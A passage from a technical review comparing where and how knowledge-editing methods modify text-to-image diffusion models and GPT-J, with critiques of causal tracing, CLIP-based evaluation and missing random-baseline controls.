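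The editing method can matter even when the site stays the same. Arad and colleagues fine-tuned a matrix that ReFACT edits, to make the Tower of Pisa look like the Eiffel Tower. The prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" then produced the tower without the couple, and "The Colosseum" also produced the Eiffel Tower. ReFACT avoided both errors. These are selected examples, but they show that editing a good location isn't enough to prevent such errors.

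TIME's tuning results allow a similar comparison between key and value matrices. Editing only the value matrices, with the added "A photo of" prompts, gives 59.8% generalization and 69.4% specificity. Editing both keys and values, without the added prompts, gives 60.2% and 67.8%. At nearly equal generalization, leaving the keys unedited raises specificity by less than two points, compared with four points between versions not matched for generalization.

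Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole text encoder. In one setting, this generalized almost as well as TIME (67.1% against 67.8%), but its specificity was 37.7% against TIME's 65.4%. This gap can't be attributed to the site alone, because the method changed too. The fine-tuning had no penalty for moving away from the original weights, only weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. A fairer test of the site would add TIME's penalty to the fine-tuning.

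### Switching off neurons

Basu and colleagues also tried a much smaller site. Within the layers that LocoGen had located in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they looked for individual neurons (single entries of the key and value vectors) that respond to an artist's style. They compared each neuron's activity on prompts with and without the artist's name, and ranked the neurons by z-score, which measures the difference relative to its normal variation. Then they switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons while the model generated images.

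Switching off neurons lowered the CLIP score between the pictures and the artist's style, and switching off more of them removed more of the style. Doing so also made the pictures worse, which Basu and colleagues attribute to neurons that also help represent other visual attributes. A lower CLIP score is therefore ambiguous, because a drop in picture quality alone can make a picture look less like a Van Gogh.

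Repeatedly switching off 100 random neurons in the same layers would provide a baseline. If that lowered the style score nearly as much as switching off the selected neurons, the ranking would have contributed little. It would be more informative to compare the selected set with a random set that removes the same amount of style, and to test whether switching off the selected neurons reduces image quality less. The random set may need to be several times larger.

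The ranking compares Van Gogh prompts with prompts that name no artist, so a neuron that responds to any famous painter would rank as highly as one that responds only to Van Gogh. Switching off the more general neuron could also damage images in Monet's style. Comparing against prompts that name other artists would favor neurons specific to Van Gogh, and testing the edit on those artists would show whether this change worked.

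### Why the sites disagree

Researchers have edited several different parts of Stable Diffusion successfully, including parts that causal tracing didn't pick out.

| Method | Edited weights | How the researchers chose them | Alternatives tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | First self-attention layer of the text encoder | Causal tracing | The other 11 self-attention layers, which failed |
| ReFACT | MLP layer 7 or 9 of the text encoder | Scores on tuning entries | Nine or more other MLP layers, which worked |
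| TIME | Keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers | Text and image meet there | Values alone, which worked less well |
| LocoEdit | Keys and values in a few adjacent cross-attention layers | Different prompts in different layers | All layers, in example pictures |

Basu and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that cross-attention layers aren't causally important, except for one that matters for action. TIME shows that editing these layers still works.

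Part of the conflict comes from the tests. Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, while the other cross-attention layers still receive the corrupted text. If several layers each contribute part of the style, restoring one may not be enough, but changing all 16 will be. Similarly, tracing may have found no single decisive state in SD-XL's text encoders because there are two of them, and restoring a state in one leaves the other corrupted.

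Tracing in the U-Net is also complicated by the fact that a layer's activations contain the developing picture as well as the text's influence on it. When Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored one, the right object still appeared. A layer can pass this test because it carries the image forward, even if the knowledge needed to draw the object is elsewhere.

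The editing methods also compute their edits differently. Each layer of a text encoder adds its output to a running vector for each token, and later layers take the sum as input. DiffQuickFix changes what one layer adds, using the same layer's output for another prompt. Editing layer 5 this way leaves what layers 0 to 4 added unchanged. ReFACT instead searches for an output that produces the desired final representation, so it can compensate for what earlier layers added. This would explain why DiffQuickFix works in only one layer and ReFACT works in all 11 that Arad and colleagues tried.

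The two methods also edit different components. Running ReFACT's search on the self-attention layers or DiffQuickFix's substitution on the MLPs would separate the effect of the method from that of the component, but nobody has done either.

Arad and colleagues tested why ReFACT beats TIME by modifying TIME to be more like ReFACT. On the RoAD tuning entries, unmodified TIME scored 42% on generalization and 79% on specificity. When it edited only the end-of-sequence token and targeted the new name directly, it scored 31% and 94%. No version did well overall, and they conclude that the choice of component to edit explains the gap between the methods. That conclusion seems too strong, since every version used TIME's formula rather than ReFACT's search for a new output.

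A third explanation is that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the concept. After DiffQuickFix removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" could still produce it. After it replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edits had stopped the names from producing the images, but Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts remain in the U-Net.

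These explanations are compatible and together resolve most of the apparent contradiction. They also weaken the argument that an edit is precise because it changes the site that stores the knowledge.

### The same gap in language models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this argument directly in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model knew, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. Their two main measures were

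tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The tracing effect uses the probability of the true answer, and is 1 if restoring a layer fully repairs the corrupted model. The rewrite score uses the probability of the false answer before and after the edit, and is 1 if the edit raises that probability to 1.

At layer 6, ROME's usual site in this model, the tracing effect and the rewrite score had a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, the correlation should be positive. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

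The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little difference among the other layers for anything to predict.

Hase and colleagues also ran tests with more room for differences, using four editing methods on five tasks. These included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer when its input was corrupted, which closely imitates causal tracing. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result also held when they measured success on paraphrases, or specificity on similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris.

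They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters.

There are good defenses of causal tracing, several of them from the paper itself. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Tracing may also correctly show where information is during a normal run, even if that isn't the best place to intervene. The experiments cover only short English statements in two fairly small models, so they can't establish whether the same is true of image generators.

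The evidence from image generators is mixed. ReFACT's results look much like those in GPT-J, because tracing found only one important state in the text encoder, but edits worked in every MLP layer that Arad and colleagues tried. In DiffQuickFix, by contrast, edits worked only in the layer that tracing picked. But this comparison averages over concepts. Earlier language-model research also found agreement between tracing and editing in averages, and Hase and colleagues found that this agreement disappeared for individual facts.

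The same test would be hard to run on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because tracing finds the same layer for every concept. The test needs sites that differ between concepts, as they do in the U-Net. An evaluator could locate each of 50 artists' styles, edit each artist at every candidate site, and check whether specificity is better at the artist's own site than at other artists' sites.

### When CLIP picks the site and grades the edit

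Basu and colleagues used CLIP scores both to find the site and to measure the edit. For LocoEdit, they also took the prompts for both steps from the same collection.

Chance alone makes the winning site look better than it is. If all 15 pairs of layers were equally good, and their average CLIP scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.005, the lowest of the 15 would fall about 0.009 below the true average. Measuring the winner again on new prompts and seeds removes this advantage.

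Testing on new prompts doesn't help if CLIP scores are systematically wrong. To locate a style, LocoGen picks the layers that give the lowest CLIP score with the full original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". It can therefore pick layers that ruin the house as well as layers that remove the style. If an edit to those layers also ruins the house, the score will again be low and the edit will count as a success. The search for facts is less prone to this error because it looks for a higher score with the new answer, which a ruined picture is unlikely to get.

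A better procedure would be to choose the site using one set of prompts and one judge, fix that choice, and then have a different judge grade edits at the chosen site and at control sites on new prompts. Human raters could do this grading without knowing which site produced each picture. The raters in the LocoGen study confirmed that the located layers had an effect, but they saw no pictures from other layers, so they couldn't confirm that the layers chosen using CLIP were the best ones.

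### Diffusion transformers and sparse features

Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar attention blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three of them, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, and avoided much of the circularity. They didn't use CLIP to choose the blocks. Instead, they measured how much the words for a concept add to the image in each block:

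contribution = ‖ Σₕ aₕ vₕ Oₕ ‖

Here h runs over the block's attention heads, aₕ is the attention from a piece of the image to the word, vₕ is the word's value vector, and Oₕ is the head's output matrix. The researchers averaged this quantity over the image, several prompts and several seeds, and picked the blocks with the highest totals.

They then gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". They used separate prompts for this check and evaluated the results with CLIP, the question-answering model LLaVA, and CSD, a measure of artistic style.

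In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh around 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did. A test like the one in GPT-J would need these differences between concepts.

The contribution score measures how much a word adds but not what it adds. A block with large values may score highly for every word, which could be one reason some blocks in PixArt-α dominate across many concepts. Dividing each block's score for "Batman" by its average score for ordinary words would show which blocks are specific to Batman.

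Zarei and colleagues also fine-tuned only the located blocks, both to remove concepts and to teach the model new subjects from a few photographs. They report that this preserved unrelated and surrounding content better than fine-tuning all blocks, and reproduced the new subjects better. This supports restricting the edit, but leaves open how much the choice of blocks contributed, because training fewer blocks could reduce side effects by itself. One could test this by fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen blocks until they reproduce the subject equally well, then comparing the side effects.

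If location affects how well an edit spares neighboring concepts, the effect should be easier to find in FLUX than in Stable Diffusion, though nobody seems to have tested this. FLUX updates its representation of the text from block to block, so the overlap between a concept and its neighbors can change, whereas in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention that overlap is the same everywhere.

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for sites smaller than a layer. These networks break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An editor can then suppress the features that respond to a concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) takes this approach and argues that local updates may remove concepts as effectively as large-scale fine-tuning, with much less computation. In one of its experiments, fine-tuning a single cross-attention block without running the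 full denoising process cut the time per training step to 53.6% of the original. The saving comes from skipping denoising steps, so it shows that training is more efficient but not whether the edit has side effects.

Editing a small site can still have large side effects, as the collapse in SAeUron's average CLIP score showed. SAeUron also uses a sparse autoencoder, and autoencoder features need the same control as neurons. Here, that means suppressing random features about as active as the selected ones. Without this control, a drop in the target's score could be due to any disturbance of the layer rather than to the selected features.
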